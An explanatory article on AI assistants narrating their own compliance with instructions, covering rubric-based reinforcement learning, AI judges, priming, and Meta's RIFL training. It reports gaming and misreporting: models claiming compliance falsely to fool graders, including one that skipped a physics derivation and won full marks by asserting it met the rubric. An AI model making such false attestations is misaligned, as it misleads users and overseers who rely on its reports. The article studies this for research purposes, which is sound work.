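# AI models that narrate their own compliance with instructions

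## What it is for a model to narrate its own compliance

Compliance narration is text in an answer where an AI assistant reports, without being asked, that it followed the instructions. Suppose the owner of a kitchen shop asks an assistant to describe a kettle for her website in under sixty words and without superlatives. The assistant writes, "The Arden kettle holds 1.2 litres, boils in four minutes and has a handle that stays cool." It then adds, "I avoided superlatives and kept the description brief." The description is fine, but the added line is about her request, and her customers will read it if she pastes the whole answer into her website.

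A requirement like hers is a constraint, and one that forbids something, such as "no superlatives" or "do not mention price", is a negative constraint. Models presumably narrate their compliance with negative constraints more than with others, because obeying them leaves no trace in the text. A reader can see that a list is bulleted but is unlikely to notice that superlatives are missing.

Models narrate their compliance in four ways. They announce it before the text begins ("Here is a description that meets your requirements"). They add a note after each item in a list, often in brackets ("This one mentions the capacity"). They state at the end that the whole answer complies ("All of your instructions have been followed"). They also mention something forbidden to say that they left it out, as in the kettle answer. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta on training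 models to follow instructions, includes a single answer, a set of kindergarten jokes, that contains all four.

Compliance narration is easy to confuse with flattery and self-praise. Flattery is praise for the user or the question, and it need not mention any constraint. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a grading criterion that lists flattery separately from "metacommentary", meaning remarks about the query or the interaction itself. Compliance narration is closer to metacommentary. It also overlaps with self-praise, which is explicit praise of an answer within the answer itself. For example, "a perfect description that meets every requirement" is both compliance narration and self-praise, while "a crisp, elegant description" is only self-praise.

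Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. A sentence in that reasoning such as "no superlatives, so 'finest' has to go" helps shape the answer that follows. On a test of difficult instructions, He and colleagues compared models with full and minimal reasoning. With minimal reasoning, the average share of answers that met every criterion fell from 68.4% to 60.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 63.8% to 58.2% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, though it barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro. A statement of compliance at the end of an answer cannot help in this way, because the text it describes has already been written.

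An opening announcement is less clear-cut. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so "here is a description without superlatives" might serve as a reminder. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), a study of how well models keep formatting instructions while doing other tasks, found that clearer framing plus a reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many settings. A reminder in the model's own words may work too, but the model can write it in its reasoning, where no customer will see it.

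Finally, a model may admit that it did not meet a constraint: "This runs to seventy words, because the safety notice alone takes thirty." The shop owner needs to know that. Such an admission is not compliance narration, and a fix for narration should not suppress it. The term also excludes reports that somebody requested, such as the confessions that OpenAI trains models to write separately, after the answer.

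### Kept or broken, announced or not

Whether an answer keeps a constraint is one question and whether it narrates is another, so there are four possibilities.

| | No narration | Narration |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint kept | Nothing is wrong. | The statement is true, but the reader did not ask for it and may have to delete it. |
| Constraint broken | The answer fails, and a reader who checks can see how. | The answer fails and also contains a false statement that it succeeded, which discourages checking. |

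The worst of these cases is plainly the one where a model breaks a constraint and still narrates its compliance. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The task was to derive a result in statistical physics. The model described the derivation without giving it, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and received full marks from the AI system that scored the response.

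A much more ordinary false attestation is "This meets all your requirements" when one requirement out of eight has failed. The prompts in *AdvancedIF* have between six and ten criteria on average, and the annotators kept only prompts that a model had already failed. On these, OpenAI's GPT-5, the best system in the comparison in late 2025, met every criterion 77.9% of the time. If it had ended each answer with a blanket attestation, more than a fifth of the attestations would have been false.

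The kettle description is an example of kept constraints, which are the awkward case for anyone who wants to measure the habit. Tests of instruction following usually check each constraint separately and record a pass or a fail. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* relies entirely on small programs for this. Programs cannot check a quality such as tone, so *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses a language model to score constraints of that kind from 0 to 10. The kettle answer passes either sort of check because it has fewer than sixty words and no superlatives. It would get the same score without the line about superlatives. The checks therefore give the same result for text the shop owner can publish and text she has to edit first. They cover only the constraints she stated, and hardly anyone thinks to add "and don't tell me that you did it".

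A compliance check occasionally catches narration by accident, because the narration itself breaks a constraint the response had otherwise kept. "I have not mentioned the price" mentions the price. An extra line can push a 58-word description over the limit. If the shop owner wanted the text to end with her web address, a statement of compliance after the address breaks that constraint. Instructions about how an answer ends are fragile even without narration. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* found that compliance with them fell the most when the model had other work to do, by up to 50%.

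Even a strong grader may miss the surplus line unless it is told to look for it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on medical and science questions, with a strong AI grader scoring its answers against lists of criteria. Other strong graders then compared its answers with those of the original model. Graders that had the list preferred the trained model, but graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become less concise, less relevant and less accurate. The study was not about narration, but the same problem applies, because a grader with a list tends to miss what the list leaves out.

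### How models are trained and graded

Why would a model write such lines at all? The answer needs a little background on how developers make assistants.

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. One way to turn it into an assistant is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, written by a person or a stronger model. Training adjusts the model so that each successive word of the example becomes more probable. This applies to the mannerisms of an example as well as its substance, so if the examples end with "this meets your requirements", the model learns to end its answers that way too.

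In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers rather than learning from example answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more probable. Scoring can be simple in mathematics, where a program can compare the final result with the known one. A product description has no known result, so developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer. An AI judge, a language model that some papers call a verifier, then scores the model's answers using the rubric. When that score is used as the reward, the method is called rubric-based reinforcement learning.

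Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical arrangement. A language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. The model in training writes sixteen answers to the prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judges every one. In one version of the method the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. For the kettle, let "no superlatives" weigh 5, "states the capacity" 3 and "under sixty words" 2. An answer that does all three scores 1. An answer that calls the product "our finest kettle" and is otherwise in order scores 5/10, or 0.5.

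All of this depends on the judge model, and judge models make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the decisions of several judges with the majority vote of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its science judgements. The figures were 37.1% and 31.0% for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about 4% for GPT-5. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared an AI examiner with human examiners on the written part of a Polish legal qualifying exam. The AI examiner overvalued verbosity and conformity of style, and sometimes scored a fatally flawed ruling close to the pass mark.

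A model can learn to serve those tastes. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Some authors use the term more strictly: *RubricArmor* (2026), following work from 2022, reserves it for cases in which a higher measured reward makes the real result worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it as learning to cater to the preferences of the training judge, and looks for it by having a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into a formula. They write the judge's score as

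J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is what the judge's biases add, and ε is noise. Hacking is under way when the average of B rises during training while the average of r_true stands still or falls. Among the biases they list is a taste for self-certification, which is an answer's assertion that it is correct, complete or compliant, offered in place of showing it. The same list has separate entries for verbosity and for sycophancy, the flattering of the user.

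Take the kettle again, with invented numbers. "Our finest kettle" scores 0.5. Add "I avoided superlatives", and if the judge takes the statement at face value the score is 1. Say that the model slips on superlatives in one answer out of five and that the extra line rescues one slip in four. The line then earns 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025 on average. That is very little, but nothing in the rubric charges for it. Where all sixteen answers to a prompt keep the ban, the line makes no difference to the reward; where some slip, it pays. A habit that training strengthens on the second kind of prompt will probably spill over to the first. So even true narration, in answers that had nothing to hide, could be a by-product of a judge that believes false narration. (A penalty on length, which some training runs include, might wipe out a gain this small.)

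### A failure in its own right?

One reason to treat narration as a distinct failure is that people often ask an assistant for text they will use as it is, such as a product page, an email, a caption, or a block of data that another program will read. A sentence about the request doesn't belong in that text, so somebody has to remove it. If the shop owner's software publishes descriptions automatically, the sentence will be published too.

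It can also be unclear who the line is for. The shop owner set the constraint and can see for herself that the text contains no superlatives. A grader with a checklist has more use for the reminder. In the physics answer, the line plainly doesn't suit the person who asked, since the question did not mention a rubric. Ordinary chat is harder to interpret. The user wrote the constraint, so the line may well be meant for her, much as a freelance copywriter might mention that a piece came in under length, although the copywriter would say this in the covering email and not in the copy.

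A line such as "I avoided superlatives" seems to be padding, but it is also a claim that can be false. A general demand for concision would deal with the padding. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, grades answers from 1 to 7 on "Necessity", and an answer earns the 7 only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. The kettle line fails by that standard, and no special concept is needed to see why. But padding is seldom false in a way that matters, and if the text above the line contains the word "finest", the false claim is a worse fault than the added length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists two similar faults separately among the ways to exploit a rubric: writing long, thin answers that look complete, and repeating the rubric's keywords without doing the work, as in "I have ensured safety". The survey offers this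 list as a synthesis of the literature and does not count it among the established findings.

The other objection, that narration is a useful kind of transparency, deserves more sympathy, and its force depends on how the model behaves when it fails. A statement of compliance informs the reader only to the extent that the model makes it more often after keeping a constraint than after breaking one. The ratio P(narration | kept) / P(narration | broken) measures this. Suppose that a model narrates after 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures. The ratio is 3, and a reader who was 80% confident that the answer complied can raise her confidence to about 92%. If the model narrates after everything, the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing. Training that rewards the statement whether or not it is true pushes the ratio towards 1. An honest report is also more useful when the reader can't easily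 check compliance herself. She can see at a glance whether an answer contains superlatives, but not whether a coding assistant left the customer database alone.

Narrating compliance deserves a separate name when the text has to work as written, and when the claim of compliance could be false without the reader noticing. A true remark at the end of a casual chat can simply be called wordy. Whether a stronger criticism is justified depends on where the habit comes from, because a line that a model learned to write to please a grader is a symptom of a larger problem than wordiness.

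### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that graders reward narration. If so, models should narrate more as they train against an AI judge, and the judge's scores should fall when it is told to ignore claims of compliance. The cases that fit best involve small and mid-sized models in research experiments. It is harder to say how far the explanation applies to the assistants people use every day. Shan and Shao point to technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that commercial developers train with rubric-like criteria, but note that the companies often document the practice only in part.

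Models may also learn narration by imitating example answers. If so, the narration should be present after supervised fine-tuning, before any judge has rewarded it, and examples with less narration should reduce it. Imitation and reward can also work together, as Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect they did in the physics case. A stronger model wrote the example answers after being shown the rubric and told to maximise the score. Those answers may have introduced claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning could then have amplified.

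The remaining explanation is that the prompt's wording elicits narration. A request with eight numbered constraints looks like a checklist, and ticking off a checklist is a natural way to continue it. If so, the same model, with no further training, should narrate more when the constraints arrive as an emphatic list than when they appear in passing. Even a small model can easily do this. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to include self-praise in its answers, it did so in 95% of 300 trials. But they asked for it directly, which a shop owner who types "no superlatives" does not do.

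## Chat assistants that say what they left out

In everyday chat, compliance narration is often only half a sentence long. An assistant told to avoid jargon ends its answer with "I avoided jargon". After a user complains about padding, it opens with "Here's the straight answer, no fluff", and if the product stores the user's preferences, it may begin with "Since you prefer short replies". Both of these openers add padding that the user didn't want.

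Chat assistants often remark on fluff or length in response to custom instructions, which a user types once on a settings page and the product gives to the model at the start of every conversation. A user may have written "no fluff" in March and forgotten it by June, but the model still receives it alongside a question about train times. Some products also store notes about the user from earlier conversations, called memories, and supply them in the same way. A standing preference can therefore look much like a new request, which people tend to acknowledge.

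### Why a forbidden subject is the worst case

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a short toast for her brother's fortieth birthday and adds, "Do not mention the divorce." The assistant writes a good toast about his cooking and his car, but underneath it adds, "I have not mentioned the divorce," which mentions the divorce. Instructions to include something don't have this problem. "I have included his cooking" is redundant, but the toast still follows the instruction.

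If the whole answer goes out to the family, the line breaks her constraint, even though she could charitably read her instruction as covering only the toast above it. A vaguer line wouldn't help much, because relatives who read "I left out the subject you asked me to avoid" will start guessing, and will guess correctly. People forbid subjects, such as a diagnosis, a rival's name or unannounced redundancies, when mentioning them would do some damage, so the stakes also tend to be higher than with other constraints.

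Two maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) help to explain why the line reads so badly. Grice argued that people interpret one another on the assumption that speakers are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more (the maxim of quantity) and keeping to what is relevant (the maxim of relation). When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for a reason that would make it worth saying. In a sailors' joke, a ship's mate resents the captain for logging the mate's one drunken evening, and takes revenge by writing in the log, "The captain was sober today." The entry is true, but it makes the captain look like a drunk, because nobody would record his sobriety unless it were unusual. A birthday guest who reads "I have not mentioned the divorce" will likewise conclude that somebody thought the divorce needed suppressing.

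In "The Contexts of Plausible Denial" (1965), the psychologist Peter Wason showed people eight numbered circles, seven of one colour and one of another, and timed them as they completed affirmative and negative sentences. People completed a denial such as "circle 4 is not red" more easily when circle 4 was the only one in the set that wasn't red. A listener might well have assumed that it was red like the others, so the denial corrected a plausible mistake.

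The sister's instruction to the assistant has already raised the possibility that the toast will mention the divorce. A denial therefore fits their conversation about as well as it fits the odd circle, and a human assistant might say the same thing. The guests never saw the instruction and weren't expecting the toast to mention the divorce, so a denial introduces the idea that the sister wanted to keep out. Even for her the denial is of little use, because she can check ninety words herself in half a minute.

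Grice and Wason were writing about people, but their work explains why readers find these lines odd and suggests where a model might have picked them up. People mostly write denials when the subject has already come up, and an instruction to avoid a subject brings it up. A model trained on human writing could plausibly have learned to follow a ban with a denial. This is a conjecture about training, and neither theory provides a way to test it.

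### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks assistants to avoid "self-aggrandizing" and "clichéd phrases", and not to repeat "substantial parts of the user's request". "Here's the straight answer, no fluff" is plainly a cliché. The guidance applies less clearly to "I avoided jargon", which is barely a boast and repeats only a word or two of the request. OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new guidance on teenagers, false premises and being clear about capabilities and limits, plus some small edits, but nothing about announcing compliance.

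OpenAI is much stricter about text that a program will read. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer asks for an HTML form with no markdown formatting, and a reply that opens with "Sure!" counts as a violation because the developer's software may insert the output directly into a file. Without the formatting instruction, OpenAI prefers the reply with text around the code. The toast falls between these cases. The sister is chatting, which is the setting OpenAI assumes by default, but she will copy the reply. Other parts of the Spec tend to favour giving the text alone. OpenAI wants assistants to favour "an immediately usable artifact", such as a complete email. In another example, a user asks the assistant to add free shipping to a bakery's tweet, and the approved reply is the new tweet, with no mention of the change.

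In one of the Spec's examples, however, a user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. In the approved answer, the assistant adds, "I've tried to make sure each line has either 9 or 13 syllables", and suggests that the user check. The same answer without the note is a violation. So OpenAI does want a compliance note, provided that compliance is uncertain and the note makes this clear. That seems right for syllables, because language models count them badly and people take a while to check them. The example doesn't support a note like "I have not mentioned the divorce", because there is little uncertainty about whether the model complied.

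In another example from the Spec, a user wants a resignation letter by tomorrow. The approved reply begins "In the past, you've indicated", mentions that the user is saving for a home, and raises the problem before drafting anything. The memory changes the advice here, so the user needs to know about it to disagree. "Since you prefer short replies" adds nothing the user can't see from the reply's length, though it might be useful once if the stored preference is out of date and the user wants to delete it. OpenAI does reject some unrequested personal remarks, such as a compliment on the user's sense of style in a weather report, but that rule covers comments about the user, not statements about the answer.

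All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The release notes come closer to recording actual behavior, since they show which habits OpenAI decided to fix. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in one ChatGPT model, and two weeks later it cut back teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The year's fixes do not include compliance narration.

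Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, the instructions it places before every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the English text, includes the version of 9 November. Under that version, Claude generally does not "quote or paraphrase parts of the user's messages", because this can seem rude. Read strictly, the rule covers "since you asked me to avoid jargon" and would also cover the line about the divorce, although Anthropic probably had ordinary parroting in mind. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" and the stock phrase "honest caveat" because, it explains, Claude is honest by default and words meant to convince the reader of this "come off as disingenuous". The same reasoning applies to "no fluff", which is unnecessary when an answer has none.

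Two narrower rules in the same prompt address narration more directly. One is that Claude should avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior" when a user shows signs of losing touch with reality. The other is that Claude "doesn't open with what it won't do" when somebody asks for help with a ballot. Anthropic evidently saw a need to discourage such commentary in these settings, but it has not made this a general rule.

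The ban on "honestly" is also the closest thing here to a documented user complaint about narration. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks changes to these prompts, describes the ban as a response to "a common complaint about Claude's style". That complaint is about words used to vouch for the answer's sincerity, which is similar to a complaint about narration but not the same.

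Neither the Spec nor the Opus 5 prompt contains an instruction to apply a stored preference or memory without announcing it, but Anthropic may well have an unpublished one. When Willison asked Claude about a rule he couldn't find in the published prompt, Claude replied that the product adds other instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, including notes on the memory system. Willison accepted this explanation, though a model's account of its own instructions deserves some caution.

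### Does naming a thing put it in the answer?

Nobody appears to have measured how often deployed assistants narrate their compliance with constraints, negative or otherwise. Researchers have studied the related question of whether naming a forbidden thing in a prompt makes the model more likely to mention it. Castricato and colleagues called this the pink elephant problem in 2024, and later work has examined what happens inside a model.

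Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana first measured the probability that the model would give this word with no ban in the prompt, and called it the semantic pressure, P₀. The second version of each prompt told the model not to use the word. Sixteen sampled answers per prompt gave 40,000 in all, and the chance of a violation followed the curve

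p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

On this curve, a word the model would never have chosen anyway still appears about 5% of the time, and a word it was certain to choose appears about 45% of the time. The measured rates were close, at 5% where P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% where it was 0.8 or more. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

Rana's figures only partly support the common claim that banning a word backfires because naming it primes the model to use it. In the 903 prompts with the highest pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 where the model complied and 0.19 where it failed. The weighted average is a drop of about 0.56, so forbidding a likely word by name makes it much less likely. In the low-pressure prompts, the word was already unlikely, so a ban could do little to reduce its probability. The ban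 lowered it by an average of 0.02 in the 942 prompts where the model complied and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where it failed. These changes nearly cancel, leaving the word about as likely as before across the group.

The change of direction follows almost entirely from how the study defines failure, although Rana says it does not and treats the rise of 0.41 as a sign of priming. A prompt counts as a failure when the forbidden word is the model's top choice under the ban, and a word that starts below 0.2 is very unlikely to become the top choice unless its probability rises. The number of such failures is more informative than the size of the rise. There were 62 out of 1,004, or about 6%, so priming happens but is uncommon. Across all levels of pressure, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

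Qwen2.5-7B processes text through 28 successive layers, and Rana found that compliant and failing runs on high-pressure prompts looked alike until about layer 22. By the end, the forbidden word had a probability of 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 without the ban. Rana then inserted internal values from runs without the ban into runs with it. In the late layers this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in runs that had complied, while in the early layers it had no effect. This suggests that in most failures the suppression never takes hold in the final layers. A popular explanation is that the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks the "do not", but that pattern can't be what separates failures from successes, because Rana found more attention on the word than on the negation in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

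Less of this carries over to the toast than one might expect. A one-word answer leaves no room for a denial, so every violation in the experiment is a plain slip, in which the model outputs "Paris" because it failed to suppress the word. In the toast, the model left out the divorce for ninety words, then named it in a sentence about having left it out. A failure of suppression doesn't explain that sentence, because the sentence describes a suppression that had worked.

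The experiment may help explain how the sentence ends. Once a model has written "I have not mentioned the", the expected next word is the forbidden one, and Rana's model was bad at avoiding expected words. The situations are similar, but Rana's figures don't apply here because Rana measured pressure with no ban in the prompt, and here the ban itself supplies the word. The experiment also doesn't explain why the model began such a sentence. A preference among graders for such statements, or a pattern in the example answers, would explain that. Priming alone makes it only a little more plausible.

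*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) used about 5,000 templated prompts and measured the probabilities that models gave to single forbidden words. It lists as a limitation that it did not measure the text models wrote, so it has no answers in which narration could appear. *Don't Say It!* (2026) used the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying any of the words on a forbidden list. The study compared three ways to forbid words: listing them in the prompt, blocking them while the model writes, and suppressing the corresponding concepts in the model's internal representations. The prompt also ruled out words from the same root, so a ban on "divorce" would also cover "divorced".

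Only the list in the prompt resembles what the sister did, but the comparison is still useful for thinking about remedies. Blocking the word "divorce" during writing would stop the assistant from breaking the constraint, but not from narrating its compliance. It could not write "I have not mentioned the divorce", but it could still write "I have left out what you asked me to leave out".

Rana suggests phrasing instructions so that they avoid the forbidden word. The sister could ask for a toast about cooking and cars without mentioning the marriage. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing more than 80% of that product's system prompt for newer models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq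 Shihipar of Anthropic said that the company now tries to steer these models through context instead of rules like "do not do this". His reason was that the newer models do better with fewer instructions, and he did not mention priming. The Opus 5 chat prompt still forbids "honestly" by name. If Rana's result holds for larger models, this ban is sensible, because the model was presumably likely to use a word that users complain about.

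### A habit that has already started

A user who notices an assistant saying what it left out will probably ask it to stop. The assistant may reply, "Understood, I'll no longer mention what I leave out." Saying this once is ordinary courtesy. OpenAI approves of something close to it in an example where a frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides and the assistant answers "Got it!" before promising to change. It becomes a problem if the assistant repeats in each of its next five answers that it isn't mentioning what it left out.

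A model's earlier turns are part of the text it continues from, so a habit could persist because the conversation is already full of it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested how strong this effect is. They gave 13 models an instruction at the start of a conversation, such as answering in a casual persona with emoji. They then inserted 1 to 50 scripted turns in which the assistant did something else, such as writing like a formal academic. After those turns, they asked a new question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

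The models often continued the pattern of earlier turns instead of following the instruction. On tasks that called for a full answer, they followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, across all conversation lengths. Averages for individual models ranged from 4% for Hermes-4 70B to 70% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 67% and GPT-5.2 at 57%. Compliance fell to half or below after 2 contrary turns for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43 for GPT-5.2. When the instruction was to repeat one fixed phrase whatever the question, the overall average was 27%. All of these models have newer successors.

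To find out why models abandoned fixed phrases so readily, Camassa and Shiller ran two more tasks on three of the models. The first was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which required reading the question but produced the same few words again and again. Models abandoned this instruction about as readily as the fixed phrases. The second was to write a few sentences of facts on a topic unrelated to the question, and models kept following this instruction at least as well as they had on the full-answer tasks. The variety of the earlier outputs seemed to matter more than whether the model had engaged with the question. In compliance narration, the answers vary from turn to turn while the closing line hardly changes. If repetition entrenches a pattern, the closing line may be the hardest part to change, but the experiment did not separate a stock line from the varied text around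 it.

The order of events also matters. In the experiment, the instruction came before the contrary turns, just as a custom instruction such as "don't tell me how you followed my instructions" sits at the top of a conversation while the model repeatedly breaks it below. A user who complains after the sixth answer is in a better position, since the complaint comes after the bad examples and just before the next answer. The finding is a good explanation of why narration might continue, but it can't explain why an assistant would narrate in its first answer, when there is nothing yet to copy, because the scripted turns show only that a model will copy a habit somebody else put into the conversation.

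Reasoning before answering raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 followed the instruction on full-answer tasks from 57% to 92%, and raised Hermes-4 70B's rate from 4% to 60%. Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave the wrong one.

In the fixed-phrase conversations, Camassa and Shiller also asked the models to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction. The results bear on the idea that an opening announcement might work as a reminder. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, mostly because models that usually failed predicted that they would fail. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time in the main test but predicted that it would do so only 14% of the time. Making a prediction also changed how often the models complied. GPT-5.2 complied much more often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less often, and compliance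 across all the models fell by about 2.6 percentage points. These predictions were made on request, unlike a spontaneous "here is a toast that leaves out the divorce", and many were of failure. Still, they give little reason to think that a model keeps a constraint better if it first talks about whether it will.

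## Meta's instruction-following training and the kindergarten jokes

Copying earlier turns can't explain why a model narrates its compliance in its first answer, but training might. While training Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions, He and colleagues noticed lines in its answers such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" They interpreted these lines as reward hacking that misled the AI judge scoring the answers, and changed the training to stop it.

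They call their method RIFL, for Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning. Writers at the data company Surge supplied the training prompts. There were too many to write a rubric for each by hand, so He and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Maverick on a few thousand expert rubrics and had it write the rest. They scored its rubrics with F1, which combines the share of its criteria that matched the experts' with the share of the experts' criteria that it included. A perfect match scores 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790, so some rubrics still left out a criterion or added one that the experts had not listed.

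Another copy of Maverick became the judge. To train it, annotators checked model answers one criterion at a time and wrote a reason before each verdict. In one example, the answer was supposed to list hikes in the Ozarks with the trail names in bold, italics and underlining. The annotator wrote that the headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined, and marked the criterion as failed. The judge first learned to reproduce such evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more then rewarded it according to the share of its verdicts that matched an expert's.

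The judge's agreement with people, again measured by F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test. The annotators' reasons probably helped, because they refer to the hikes and headers rather than to what the answer says about them. (Wang, Shi and colleagues go further and check the passages a judge cites.) An F1 score doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are criteria the judge wrongly passed, which are the errors that could reward a false claim of compliance.

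### Why one false "yes" is worth so much

In RIFL an answer earns a reward only if the judge passes it on everything:

R = 1 if v₁ = v₂ = … = v_d = 1, and R = 0 otherwise

Here vᵢ is the judge's verdict on criterion i, and d is the number of criteria. He et al. compared this all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the fraction of criteria met, and with an even mix of the two. The all-or-nothing reward scored highest on their benchmark, with 58.1 against 53.6 for the fraction. They report 55.7 for the mix, but the three category scores beside that figure average 52.8, so 55.7 may be a misprint. They say the all-or-nothing reward did best because it pushes the model to satisfy the whole rubric, which is also how the benchmark counts success.

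The same rule increases the reward for fooling the judge. Under the weighted kettle rubric, a line that rescued one superlative slip in four added 0.025 to the average score. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each rescue raises the score from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.5 to 1, so the line adds 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.05. For slips on the sixty-word limit, which carried only a fifth of the weight in the rubric, the gain is five times what it was.

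The reward gained from a false "yes" also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each with probability p, independently of the others. A false "yes" on a failed criterion adds 1/8 to a fractional reward. It adds p⁷ on average to an all-or-nothing reward, because the other seven criteria must pass as well. That is only 0.08 for p = 0.7, but 0.48 for p = 0.9. The two gains are equal when p is about 0.74. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a weak model therefore gains little from a single false "yes", because its answers usually have several faults, while a strong model's often have just one.

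Adding up the scores for each criterion has a different weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training on medical questions, points out that each criterion is then worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can score the same as a reminder to drink water, so the model does best by collecting easy points. That strategy fails under an all-or-nothing reward, where the model has to meet the hard criterion or convince the judge that it did. A blanket claim to have met every criterion is an easy way to try to convince the judge, because it covers whichever one the model missed.

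The judge's instructions may have made this easier. The judge receives the conversation, the answer and the rubric, and replies with a verdict on each criterion followed by a "YES" or "NO" under the label "SATISFIED_ALL_REQUIREMENTS". A claim that the answer "meets all requirements" almost fills in that last field, and the instructions include no warning to disregard such claims. The model in training doesn't need access to the judge's reply format, because reinforcement learning strengthens any wording that produces more passes. The reward also has no penalty for length, although the training does penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

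### The two added criteria

He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The first is whether the model gave "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second is whether the response is complete, without the last sentence being cut off.

Because the reward is all-or-nothing, either of these can cost an answer everything. That makes the first one powerful even if the judge applies it badly. Say that the model satisfies the original rubric in four answers out of five, and that a compliance line rescues a quarter of the failures. The line raises the average reward from 0.8 to 0.85. If the judge now catches the line with probability s, the average becomes 0.85 × (1 − s), which is below 0.8 once s exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. On harder prompts the judge has to be more alert. Where only one answer in five satisfies the rubric, the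 line raises the average from 0.2 to 0.4, and the judge must catch it more than half the time to make it unprofitable. (These rates are invented, and they assume that a judge who believes the line is no less likely to notice it.)

A literal-minded judge could decide that "All instructions are followed" isn't "very verbose", since it is only four words long. The criterion also doesn't distinguish a false claim from a true one, or from an honest admission that the answer is too long. A judge might well count a long admission as self-evaluation and fail it.

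*Rubric Dropout* describes RIFL's remedy as a fixed set of criteria that penalise known failures, and objects that somebody has to write them. RIFL's criteria are only two sentences long, and the need to know the failure in advance seems the more serious limitation. *Rubric Dropout* instead omits a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a shortcut for any one of them. That might do little to stop a model from claiming that "all instructions are followed", because the claim applies to whichever criteria remain.

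### Five jokes about numbers

He and colleagues show the effect of the added criteria by printing two answers to the same prompt, one from a model trained with the criteria and one from a model trained without them. The prompt comes from a kindergarten teacher who wants up to five jokes about numbers. The jokes should be questions and answers, but not all knock-knock jokes, and should mention the numbers 1 to 10 and nothing higher. The class has been learning about fruit and vegetables, so about half the jokes should include some.

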